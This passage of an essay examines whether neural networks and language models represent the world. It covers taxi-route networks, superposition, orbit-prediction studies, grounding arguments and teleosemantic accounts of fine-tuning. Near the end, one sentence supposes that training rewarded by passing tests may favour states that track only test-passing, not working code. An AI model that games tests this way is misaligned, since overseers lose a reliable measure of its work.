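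To keep track of the taxi, the network uses its record of recent positions. Erasing that record made the current position harder to decode, while erasing the moves did not. So the network updates a running estimate rather than recalculating the position from the whole list of moves. To choose among legal turns, it uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a set of activations arranged in a circle that encodes the bearing of the destination. When they held the compass at one bearing, the taxi went roughly that way. The taxi still made legal turns after they removed the compass, but it had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

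Beckmann and colleagues think this satisfies the two main conditions for structural representation, a correspondence and its exploitation. The evidence is strongest for position, where the edits changed the network's behaviour as predicted. The streets matter too, since the encoded position has to move along them correctly for the next turn to be legal. But unlike the four-room robot, the network doesn't seem to search its map for a route. It mostly takes whichever legal turns lead towards the destination.

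### Overlapping codes

The network makes errors because of how it stores the map. A layer with two units can have only two directions at right angles. It can store more than two things only if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one direction partly activates the directions that overlap with it.

For example, suppose two units store three intersections as the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). We calculate how active an intersection is by multiplying its two numbers by the activations of the two units and adding the results. The taxi is at A, so the network writes a signal of 10 along A's direction, and noise adds 2 to the second unit. The activations are then (10, 2), and B's activity is 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.2.

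| Signal for A | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | Most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | C |

As the signal weakens, the network first mistakes A for B, its nearest neighbour, and then for C. How much this matters depends on which turns are legal. If a taxi can go only north or east from A and B, and only south or west from C, then mistaking A for B can't lead to an illegal turn, but mistaking A for C will.

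The real network packs 4,516 intersections mostly into 244 of its 1,600 dimensions, and the directions for nearest neighbours are on average only 48 degrees apart. It also tends to put intersections with the same legal turns close together. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns. For 91 per cent of the intersections, the direction was closer to the average for their own group than to any other group's average. This makes most confusions between intersections harmless, and the network can often use its record of recent positions to recover before it makes an illegal turn.

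### Where the illegal turns come from

The rides that produced the strange map were much harder than the training rides. Their destinations were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in training. In 5.4 per cent of positions in these rides, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, compared with 0.1 per cent in ordinary rides. The network's signal for the current position is much weaker in that situation. Forced detours lead to the same situation, because they make the taxi take the turn the network rates least likely, which usually leads away from the destination.

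Even so, only 8.5 per cent of the rides without detours included an illegal turn. Beckmann and colleagues traced nearly all of these turns to four causes:

- In 25 per cent of cases, the code for a wrong but fairly similar intersection became the most active.
- In 24 per cent, the right code was still the most active, but the others had enough influence to make an illegal turn likely.
- In 29 per cent, the signal was so weak that the most active code had almost nothing in common with the right one.
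- In 16 per cent, a state that makes the network stop had become active late in a long ride, and noise in the position code did the rest.

In each group, removing the noise made illegal turns much less likely.

The test with pairs of routes does not measure whether the network recognises that two routes end at the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs, and the activations gave the correct shared intersection for all of them, including 94 pairs that failed the test. The continuations failed because they made the rides long and difficult.

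The comparison with random mistakes isn't decisive either. A random mistake leaves the rest of a correct route unchanged, but a network that tracks its location incorrectly may keep giving directions from the wrong place.

Losing track of its position doesn't explain all of the network's errors. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. But in their version of the hardest detour test, the share that reached the destination rose only from 63 to 72 per cent. Either the reinforcement didn't fully fix the network's position tracking, or detours cause other problems too.

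Some of the trouble also came from the choice of network and the length of training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Jayden Teoh and colleagues report that one pass through the data, which is all the original networks had, was generally too little. They used six passes and a much narrower network, and found that adding layers helped a lot but adding width hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues tested a network of this shape with about a seventeenth as many parameters as the original, and it reached the destination on about 78 per cent of rides with detours. Its map was about as good as the larger network's, but it lost its place a third as often.

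### What the mistakes were evidence of

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to all three networks. The sceptics were wrong about the random-walk network but seem to have been largely right about the other two.

| What the network learned from | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection correctly predicted from activations | Destination reached despite detours |
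|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The first column does not necessarily conflict with the results from the original probes, which found the right intersection in more than 90 per cent of examples for every network. The methods differ, and an average over examples gives most weight to the busiest intersections.

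All three networks predicted legal turns almost perfectly and all three made mistakes on detours, so we can't tell from either fact which of them had a good map. The amount of error was a better guide, since the network with the map handled far more detours. But it still failed often enough that careful researchers concluded it had no coherent map.

The kind of error can be more informative than the number of errors. Suppose the network makes a turn that is illegal at the taxi's actual intersection but legal at the one the network's activations wrongly indicate. We can explain this turn as the result of the network misrepresenting the taxi's position, as the mice with artificially activated place cells seemed to misrepresent theirs. Such an error is evidence for a map, though we can recognise it only by examining the activations.

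Vafa and colleagues could reply that they defined a world model by a network's output, not its internal states. On their definition, a network recovers the map if it can produce all the legal routes and no others, and the random-walk network fails this test. The test is sensible for someone who wants to use the network for navigation, but poor for deciding what the network represents, because it doesn't distinguish a network with an inaccurate map from one that loses track of its position on an accurate map.

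### Planets without Newton

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. In the second well-known sceptical study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

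They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they give a trained network a small amount of data about a new task and examine how it generalises. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't read activations.

In a simpler case they studied, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers invent a task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network briefly on a few sequences labelled by their final position, see what labels it gives to others, and repeat this with many sets of labels. A network that generalises from the agent's position will give the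 two example sequences the same label every time. For sequences that end at different positions, its labels should agree only by chance.

A GPT-2-type network always chose legal moves on this line. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for treating different positions differently.

For the planets, the new tasks depended on masses, relative positions and velocities, which are what determine a planet's motion in Newton's theory. The network often generalised in the same way for planets in very different states, and differently for planets in similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it further to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

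F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

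That comparison is a little unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the force on it is hard to work out from its positions, however well one understands gravity. Predicting its acceleration would have been a better test. But the difficulty with mass doesn't explain why the formulas got the role of distance so wrong.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks often group situations by what can legally come next. When they trained networks further to reproduce Othello boards, the reproduced boards often had mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping among the intersections, where it exists alongside a detailed map and protects the network from some of its errors. So grouping situations this way doesn't show that a network represents nothing more.

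### How much of the past the network can see

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had failed to learn Newton's physics because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu and colleagues made three changes.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any other two. Even after training, the network's codes for positions preserved only the rough layout of space, and a circular orbit appeared in them as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

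That created another problem, because small errors in the predicted numbers build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They therefore added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input.

The third change was to limit how many past positions the network could see. In Newton's theory, two are enough if they are close together in time:

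r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM(Δt)² r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. If GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.040 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199) and keeps the planet on a circle.

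Liu and colleagues then used ordinary linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse. The table gives the R² for each.

| Past positions visible to the network | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees two past positions seems to calculate the force, as Newton would. One that sees 100 seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler would. The second network seems to rely less on Newton's mechanics, but it makes better long-range predictions because its method is less sensitive to noise.

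This is good evidence that the original result depended on the set-up, but it is weaker than the evidence about taxis. Liu and colleagues relied on decoding and didn't edit the activations to test whether the network uses the force. Their simulations also had a single sun of fixed mass, while the original network had to handle different masses. And they found Newton's law only in new networks that they trained, whereas Beckmann and colleagues found a map in the original taxi network.

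A network's failure to find Newton's law also doesn't show that it has no model of the orbits. The length and width of an ellipse are facts about an orbit, and a network can represent them correctly or incorrectly. But you can answer fewer questions with Kepler's model than with Newton's. Mitchell, following the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, ranks models by the questions you can answer with them, from a table of stored answers, through a map and a mechanical model of the planets, to a full simulator. To work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5 per cent heavier, you need something like the simulator.

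### General mechanisms and shortcuts in one network

A network can also contain a good general method and still give a bad answer because it uses other methods too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is normal. They distinguish three kinds of understanding that a network might have. Conceptual understanding is having one internal state for the many ways a thing can appear, such as different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects such states into facts and keeps those facts up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them.

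Their clearest example of the third kind is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, as if adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised the sums it was given and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly became almost perfect on new sums. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation round a circle and to add the rotations. A penalty for large weights had favoured this compact method and gradually removed the memorised answers.

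Large language models have much more capacity, so they can keep their shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude 3.5 combined several partial methods. One gave an approximate answer of 92, and another gave the last digit, 5. Researchers have also found a mechanism in language models that follows the form of an argument regardless of its subject, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are believable can override it. A model may therefore accept a valid argument in which apples are fruit but reject one of the same form in which they are "institutions".

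The model may have the general mechanism despite the rejection, and it may have accepted the believable argument without using that mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell from a language model's successes which mechanism produced them, so we shouldn't trust those successes as we would those of a person who has grasped a principle.

Mitchell reaches a more sceptical conclusion from similar evidence in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She cites a group of students who found that narrow rules also update Othello-GPT's board, and suggests that large language models may rely on huge "bags of heuristics". She thinks that people probably use heuristics too, but that our limited memory and energy force us to form more abstract models. This is a reasonable guess about why language models differ from us. But narrow rules can maintain an accurate board, so they are stronger evidence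 against an abstract grasp of the game than against a representation of the position.

### Asking how a network models its world

Beckmann and colleagues propose asking how a network models its world instead of whether it has a world model. That means asking which parts of the world it represents, what it uses those representations for, and when they work together. These questions help describe the taxi networks. Both of those trained on shortest routes had a working goal compass but only a poor map, so it would be misleading to say either that they had a world model or that they had none.

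The parts can also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through training and found that it developed the compass and the record of legal turns before it could tell one intersection from another. Early in training, then, a state that we might call the code for an intersection is better described as representing any place with certain legal turns.

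So the proposal doesn't remove the question of content that philosophers raised about the frog, but the edits help to answer it for the large random-walk network. When the researchers changed the encoded intersection, the network usually produced the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. A code that recorded only the legal turns wouldn't contain enough information to pick out that turn.

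## Whether a system trained on text represents the world or only text

The taxi networks learned from lists of compass directions and had no contact with Manhattan, so a sceptic could say that the code for an intersection stands only for the set of lists that the same further moves can legally continue. The doubt is more pressing for a text-bound model, a language model whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. When such a model completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", its internal states might represent Poland and Warsaw, or only how people use the two words.

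### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model can't learn what words mean from text alone. In their thought experiment, as Williams retells it, two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals turn up in similar contexts and remembers a vast number of them. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. When the islander signals "coconut", she means coconuts, but the octopus has no way to connect the signal with coconuts, so it seems to have no idea what she is talking about.

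Bender and Koller expected the octopus's deception to fail eventually, for example when the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) omits this part of the story because language models often answer such questions plausibly. The argument doesn't need it, because even perfect answers wouldn't connect the signals with coconuts. The argument resembles Searle's Chinese Room, but Searle's applies to a program whatever its connections to the world, while the octopus could presumably make the missing connection by coming ashore.

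The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had described a similar problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem when it applies to neural networks, which compute with vectors. They ask only whether the internal states of the octopus or a language model can be about coconuts without anyone interpreting them that way, and leave aside whether either *understands* anything.

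### Why a match with colour is not enough

One reply to Bender and Koller is that language models pick up the structure of the world from text. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave colour names to three language models trained only on text. They compared the models' activations with a standard system of colour coordinates, in which colours that look alike are close together. Names of similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

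Newman's objection already shows that a match alone can't make the activations represent colours. Williams adds that the match could be a side effect that explains nothing about how well the network does. People use the words "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, partly because the colours are similar. The statistics of colour words therefore mirror the similarities between the colours, and a network that mirrors the statistics will mirror those similarities too.

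The way people use colour words presumably doesn't always match how the colours look. Red and green look very different, but people often write about them together because of traffic lights and Christmas. If a model represented the two words as similar, it would be following the text. Representing them as dissimilar would be some evidence that it was following the colours, though a subtler pattern in the text might also separate the words.

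Some behaviour shows that a model can at least use such a structure. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2022 experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples that paired the names of reds with numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then work out codes for blues. Patel and Pavlick also showed it small grids of 0s with a single 1, labelled with directions. After examples of north and east, it could identify south and west, and it could also handle rotated grids. So GPT-3 used the relations among its states for colours and directions, but it could have learned them from the way people use the words.

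A bolder argument is based on similarities between different models. Researchers can compare two models by checking whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other. Larger models tend to be more alike by this measure, even when one processes images and the other text. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this is because all the models are approximating the same underlying reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

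Landau and Keren object that agreement between two models doesn't determine what either of them represents. A state that occurs in response to dogs might be about dogs or about the pattern of light they reflect, and a second model with the same structure would leave both possibilities open. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches, and that correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, though some of the more local agreement remained.

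### Five conditions for representation

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the model does, and take part in sensible patterns of reasoning. Their structure must also mirror that of what they represent, and they must have come to carry the information through a process of selection, such as training.

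They illustrate the condition about reasoning with a study of the word "mop". People judge whether something is a mop by its maker's intentions and its physical details, but the intentions hardly matter once people know the physical details. In 2023 Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about such objects and found much the same pattern in its answers. This suggests that GPT-4 has some model of how an object's history, structure and use are related, but the study tested only its behaviour and did not look inside it for the model.

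In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues examined the activations of networks trained on symbols produced by a system with hidden states. Such a system might have a hidden switch and print A 80 per cent of the time when the switch is up and 20 per cent when it is down. If both positions are equally likely at first, a single A raises the chance that the switch is up from 50 to 80 per cent. The networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, but their activations encoded the probabilities of the hidden states, arranged in the geometry that the researchers had predicted from theory.

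This is good evidence that predicting text can lead a network to track what produces the text. However, the hidden switch has no features except its effects on the symbols, and the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board. In such cases there is little difference between tracking the world and tracking the text. Geography is different, because Poland could change its capital while people went on writing the same sentences.

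The evidence for the five conditions also comes largely from different systems. Othello-GPT provides the main example of states that carry information and affect behaviour, while GPT-3 and Abdou's models provide the examples of structure. To show that a particular state represents Warsaw, we would want evidence that it meets all five conditions with respect to the city rather than the word. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what language models represent. Their survey is a strong argument against the view that these models have no representations, but a weaker answer to the octopus argument.

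### Contact through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state needs only to carry information about something in the world, and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information, to be about that thing. The second requirement comes from teleosemantics. Neither requires direct contact with the thing.

A language model can get information about coconuts from text written by people who have handled them. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts about it are about uranium because we learned of it from others. The form of the text also reflects the world. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists Caesar's actions in the order he performed them.

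Williams is more doubtful about this indirect information, because people often write about things that are absent, merely possible or fictional. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But this is mainly a problem for a state that is supposed to indicate where coconuts are now. A state that records that coconuts grow on palms could get its information from writers who had no coconut nearby.

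Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use the indirect connection to argue that a language model's words can refer to things. They rely on a tradition in the philosophy of language, associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which holds that a name refers to a person because of the history of its use. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by a name picked up from others, and a language model's words have such histories too.

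That may be right about the words, but a printed page also refers to Peano and has no states that represent him in their own right. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models get round the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using material whose meaning people have already supplied. On their view, any meaning in the output depends on human experience and practices. To show that a model's internal states have content of their own, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need their second condition, about what training selected the states to do.

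### When Poland moves its capital

Williams uses an imaginary case to show that training matters. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, and most people keep writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the language model, so it keeps answering "Warsaw" too, and the question is whether that answer is now wrong.

The answer is wrong if the model's task is to say what the capital is, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write. Williams, following Shea, holds that a system's task depends on which outcomes stabilised its behaviour in the past, so identifying a language model's task requires looking at how engineers trained it.

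In pre-training, the first stage, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then receives the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss:

L = −ln P(actual next token | preceding text)

Suppose that after the move, 95 of every 100 relevant sentences still end in "Warsaw" and 5 end in "Kraków". A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05 has an average loss of 0.20, the lowest possible. A model that reverses these probabilities to reflect that Kraków is now the capital has an average loss of 2.85. The location of the Polish government isn't part of the loss calculation, so pre-training on these sentences would push the second model back towards "Warsaw".

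Most chatbots go through further training, called fine-tuning. In a common version, people judge which of two answers is more helpful, honest and harmless. A separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for training the language model. Williams argues that this process selects against false answers *because* they are false. If so, the fine-tuned model has the task of answering truly, and "Warsaw" is a mistake from the day of the move, even if nobody notices.

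*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. Someone who rates an answer can reward it only for seeming true, so raters who haven't heard about the move will still prefer "Warsaw".

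| What training selected for | Is "Warsaw" an error after the move? |
|---|---|
| The word that people would probably write next | No, as long as they keep writing it |
| The answer that raters believe | Not until the raters hear the news |
| The true answer | Yes, from the day of the move |

Floridi and colleagues' definition of a hallucination gives a similar result to the one about belief. If *h* is the situation of the person asking, they count the model's answer as sound when

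P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that an idealised person could draw from reliable human sources. The model's answer is false, but it isn't a hallucination while those sources still give Warsaw. This is a sensible way to check a model against its sources, but it judges correctness by the human record instead of the world.

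### Whether fine-tuning selects for truth or belief

Before the move, Warsaw was the capital, so the raters believed that it was, and so they preferred the answer "Warsaw". Each step helped to cause the next, like the steps that spread the gene in Neander's antelope. The history of training therefore doesn't obviously give the model's states the function of tracking the fact rather than the belief.

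Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, favors the view that language models represent beliefs, or at least that they don't represent the world. He argues that teleosemantics is persuasive for animals that evolved to do things like feed and flee, but not for systems selected to produce suitable language. In his view, a model's selection history is connected to the world only through the human raters.

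This argument seems to prove too much. A child learning the capitals of Europe gets praise for saying what the teacher believes, but we don't conclude that the child's thoughts are about the teacher's beliefs. Also, if thousands of people rate a model's answers and many of them check the facts first, their individual mistakes will tend to cancel out, so the most useful thing for the model to track will usually be the fact. But when nearly all the raters share a mistake, training rewards the mistake. So a fine-tuned model's states could be about the world on some subjects and about popular opinion on others.

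Even if a model's states are about what people believe, the model may still be useful for finding out about Poland. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* claims more generally that a system can be competent about the world, and even understand it, without representing it directly.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, has a different objection to relying on fine-tuning. Pre-training gives language models most of their impressive abilities, so it would be odd if a relatively minor adjustment afterwards determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since some simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might produce impressive results without any.

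That is a fair reply, but their view has a consequence that many people will find as hard to accept as Swampman's lack of beliefs. Two networks could have different training histories but exactly the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network processes its input. Suppose one went through pre-training and fine-tuning, while the other went through only pre-training and reached the same values by an extraordinary coincidence. Both would produce the same answers through the same internal processing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some states of the first network could be about the world while the identical states of the second are not.

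### Whether pre-training can be enough

The coincidence matters less if pre-training alone can give states content about the world. Williams thinks this is possible, because a model may need to represent the world *in order* to predict text. For example, to predict a passage by someone with a poor grasp of geography, a model might represent the real capitals and then adjust its answer to suit the writer. It would be using the true capital to predict a probable sentence, even if that sentence was false.

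Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training favours such steps because they save space. There are far more ways to describe a fact than there are facts. If people express each of 200 capitals in 1,000 ways, a network that memorised every sentence would need to store 200,000 sentences, while one that stored the capitals and the sentence forms separately would need only about 1,200 items. They consider the argument strongest for games like Othello, where strict rules connect the moves with the board, and they make only a tentative claim about ordinary text.

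In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy", their term for inferring that a system trained to predict words can only predict words. To infer this is to mistake the objective that shaped the system for a complete description of what it does. Natural selection favours reproduction, but that doesn't mean every state of a frog's brain is about reproduction.

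So *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* needs more than the training objective to show that a pre-trained model represents only statistics about words. The taxi network had the same kind of objective, and the best explanation of its turns mentions the taxi's position. But the argument about saving space is weaker where writers' beliefs are false. If almost all writers wrongly believed that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, a compact model of what they write would have to contain that belief, and would have little use for the fact that it was false. In such cases, pre-training seems more likely to produce a model of what writers believe than of the facts.

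### Models that see, act and get results

Unlike the octopus, many current models have more than text to learn from. They also take images, use software tools, and train on tasks with results that a computer can check. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model needs neither images nor a body to have content about the world, and that neither is enough to give it such content.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. A photograph is more directly connected to its subject than a sentence is, but they doubt that CLIP represents the world, because its training rewarded only correct matches. This standard seems too strict. A state that tracks dogs would help CLIP match thousands of pictures with captions about dogs, just as a state that tracks capitals helps a language model predict thousands of sentences. If the argument about saving space works for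 text, it should work for CLIP too.

They are more convincing about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request, such as cleaning up a spilled drink, into steps that a robot can perform. The language model was not trained further on whether the robot succeeded. Its states may have been connected to a robot, but they had not been selected for how well the robot did.

In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting systems have changed since they wrote their paper. Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence learn from images, language, and the robot's posture and movements together. Training keeps some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses, it has failed, whatever anyone has written or believes about the cup. These systems are therefore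 much better candidates for representing the world than a chatbot that has learned only from people's ratings.

A similar change is possible without a robot. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method for training a model to predict the results of its actions in an environment that responds in text. Before the model opens a drawer in a simulated house, for example, it might predict "The drawer is open and there is a key in it." The environment then returns "You open the drawer. Inside you see a key." Ordinary pre-training would penalise the difference in wording. This method uses a separate network to turn both descriptions into vectors and rewards the model if the vectors are similar enough.

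*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* evaluates its method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on τ² Bench, a test of agents. Combining the method with rewards for completing tasks raised the model's score by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ² Bench, compared with using those rewards alone. In *From Word to World* (2025), language models that had learned to predict the next state in five text environments kept track of facts that the latest message didn't mention, and agents did better when they used these predictions to check an action before taking it. The benefit depended on how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered.

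The inputs and outputs in these experiments are still text, but whether there is a key in the drawer depends on the simulated house, not on what people usually write about drawers or what a rater thinks is inside. On a theory that bases content on selection, the model's states could therefore represent the state of the house. However, the network that compares the descriptions was trained on text, so the standard for what counts as the same result still comes partly from human language.

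*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys other rewards of this kind, including some that require the predicted state to match the real one exactly. Checkable rewards weaken the claim that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs, because raters no longer decide which answer is rewarded. But they don't remove the problem of the frog. If a model is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, training may favour states that track whether the program works or states that track only whether it will pass the tests.

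Tools also raise the question of which part of a system does the representing. Suppose an agent looks up the capital of Poland after the move and saves "Kraków" in its notes, but its language model would still output "Warsaw" without them. The agent will answer correctly as long as it consults the notes. Saying simply that the agent does or doesn't represent Warsaw as the capital would be misleading. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may get their content from different histories. They also think that some of the content may be alien, meaning that the model divides up the world in ways that don't correspond to any human concept.

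### Evidence that would separate the answers

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model uses the structure of the world or the structure of the text in cases where the two differ. For example, people may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and they may mention Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers would edit a layer of the network so that its states matched the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then edit it separately to match the most common pairs of words. If the model relies on the real capitals at that layer, the first edit should improve its performance more.

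The right measure of performance depends on how a model was trained. For a model that has only been pre-trained, researchers should measure how well it predicts text of many kinds, including text by people who get the capital wrong. For a model that has learned to answer truthfully, they should measure how often its answers are right.

Earlier work suggests where to make the edits. In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some language models get from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector to the activations. They took the vector from a question about Poland and added it when the model was about to name another country. The model then produced "Beijing" instead of "China" and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only made the right capital more likely. The result still shows that a relation among the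 model's states can affect its answers, which is one of the two things needed for exploitation, but it doesn't show whether that relation matches one in the world or one among words.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2023 came closer to Williams's proposal. They used probes to find directions in the activations of two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at identifying its country. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that these models had learned only to predict text, so Chen and colleagues should have scored them on the probability of the text, not the truth of their answers. The researchers also didn't compare the effect with what happens when the activations are edited to fit word statistics.

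Errors can also provide evidence. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a mistake coincides with an internal state that has the wrong value, then correcting the state to see whether the mistake disappears. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, researchers could look for a state that marks Sydney as the capital and change it to mark Canberra. If the model also changed its answers about where the Australian parliament meets and where foreign ambassadors live, it would be hard to explain the changes as a link between two words.

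To separate facts from beliefs, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model. Raters with some shared false beliefs, arranged by the researchers, would determine the first copy's reward, and a reliable check on the facts would determine the second's. The researchers could then see whether a state that both copies inherited from pre-training came to track the raters' beliefs in the first copy and the facts in the second, including on questions not used in training.

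Such an experiment would compare training histories as well as finished networks, which matters if teleosemantics is right. The two networks with identical parameters would respond identically to every probe and edit, so testing them could not reveal the difference in content that Coelho Mollo and Millière think they have. Finding out what a language model represents may therefore require records of its training, including what was rewarded and how its internal states changed as a result.
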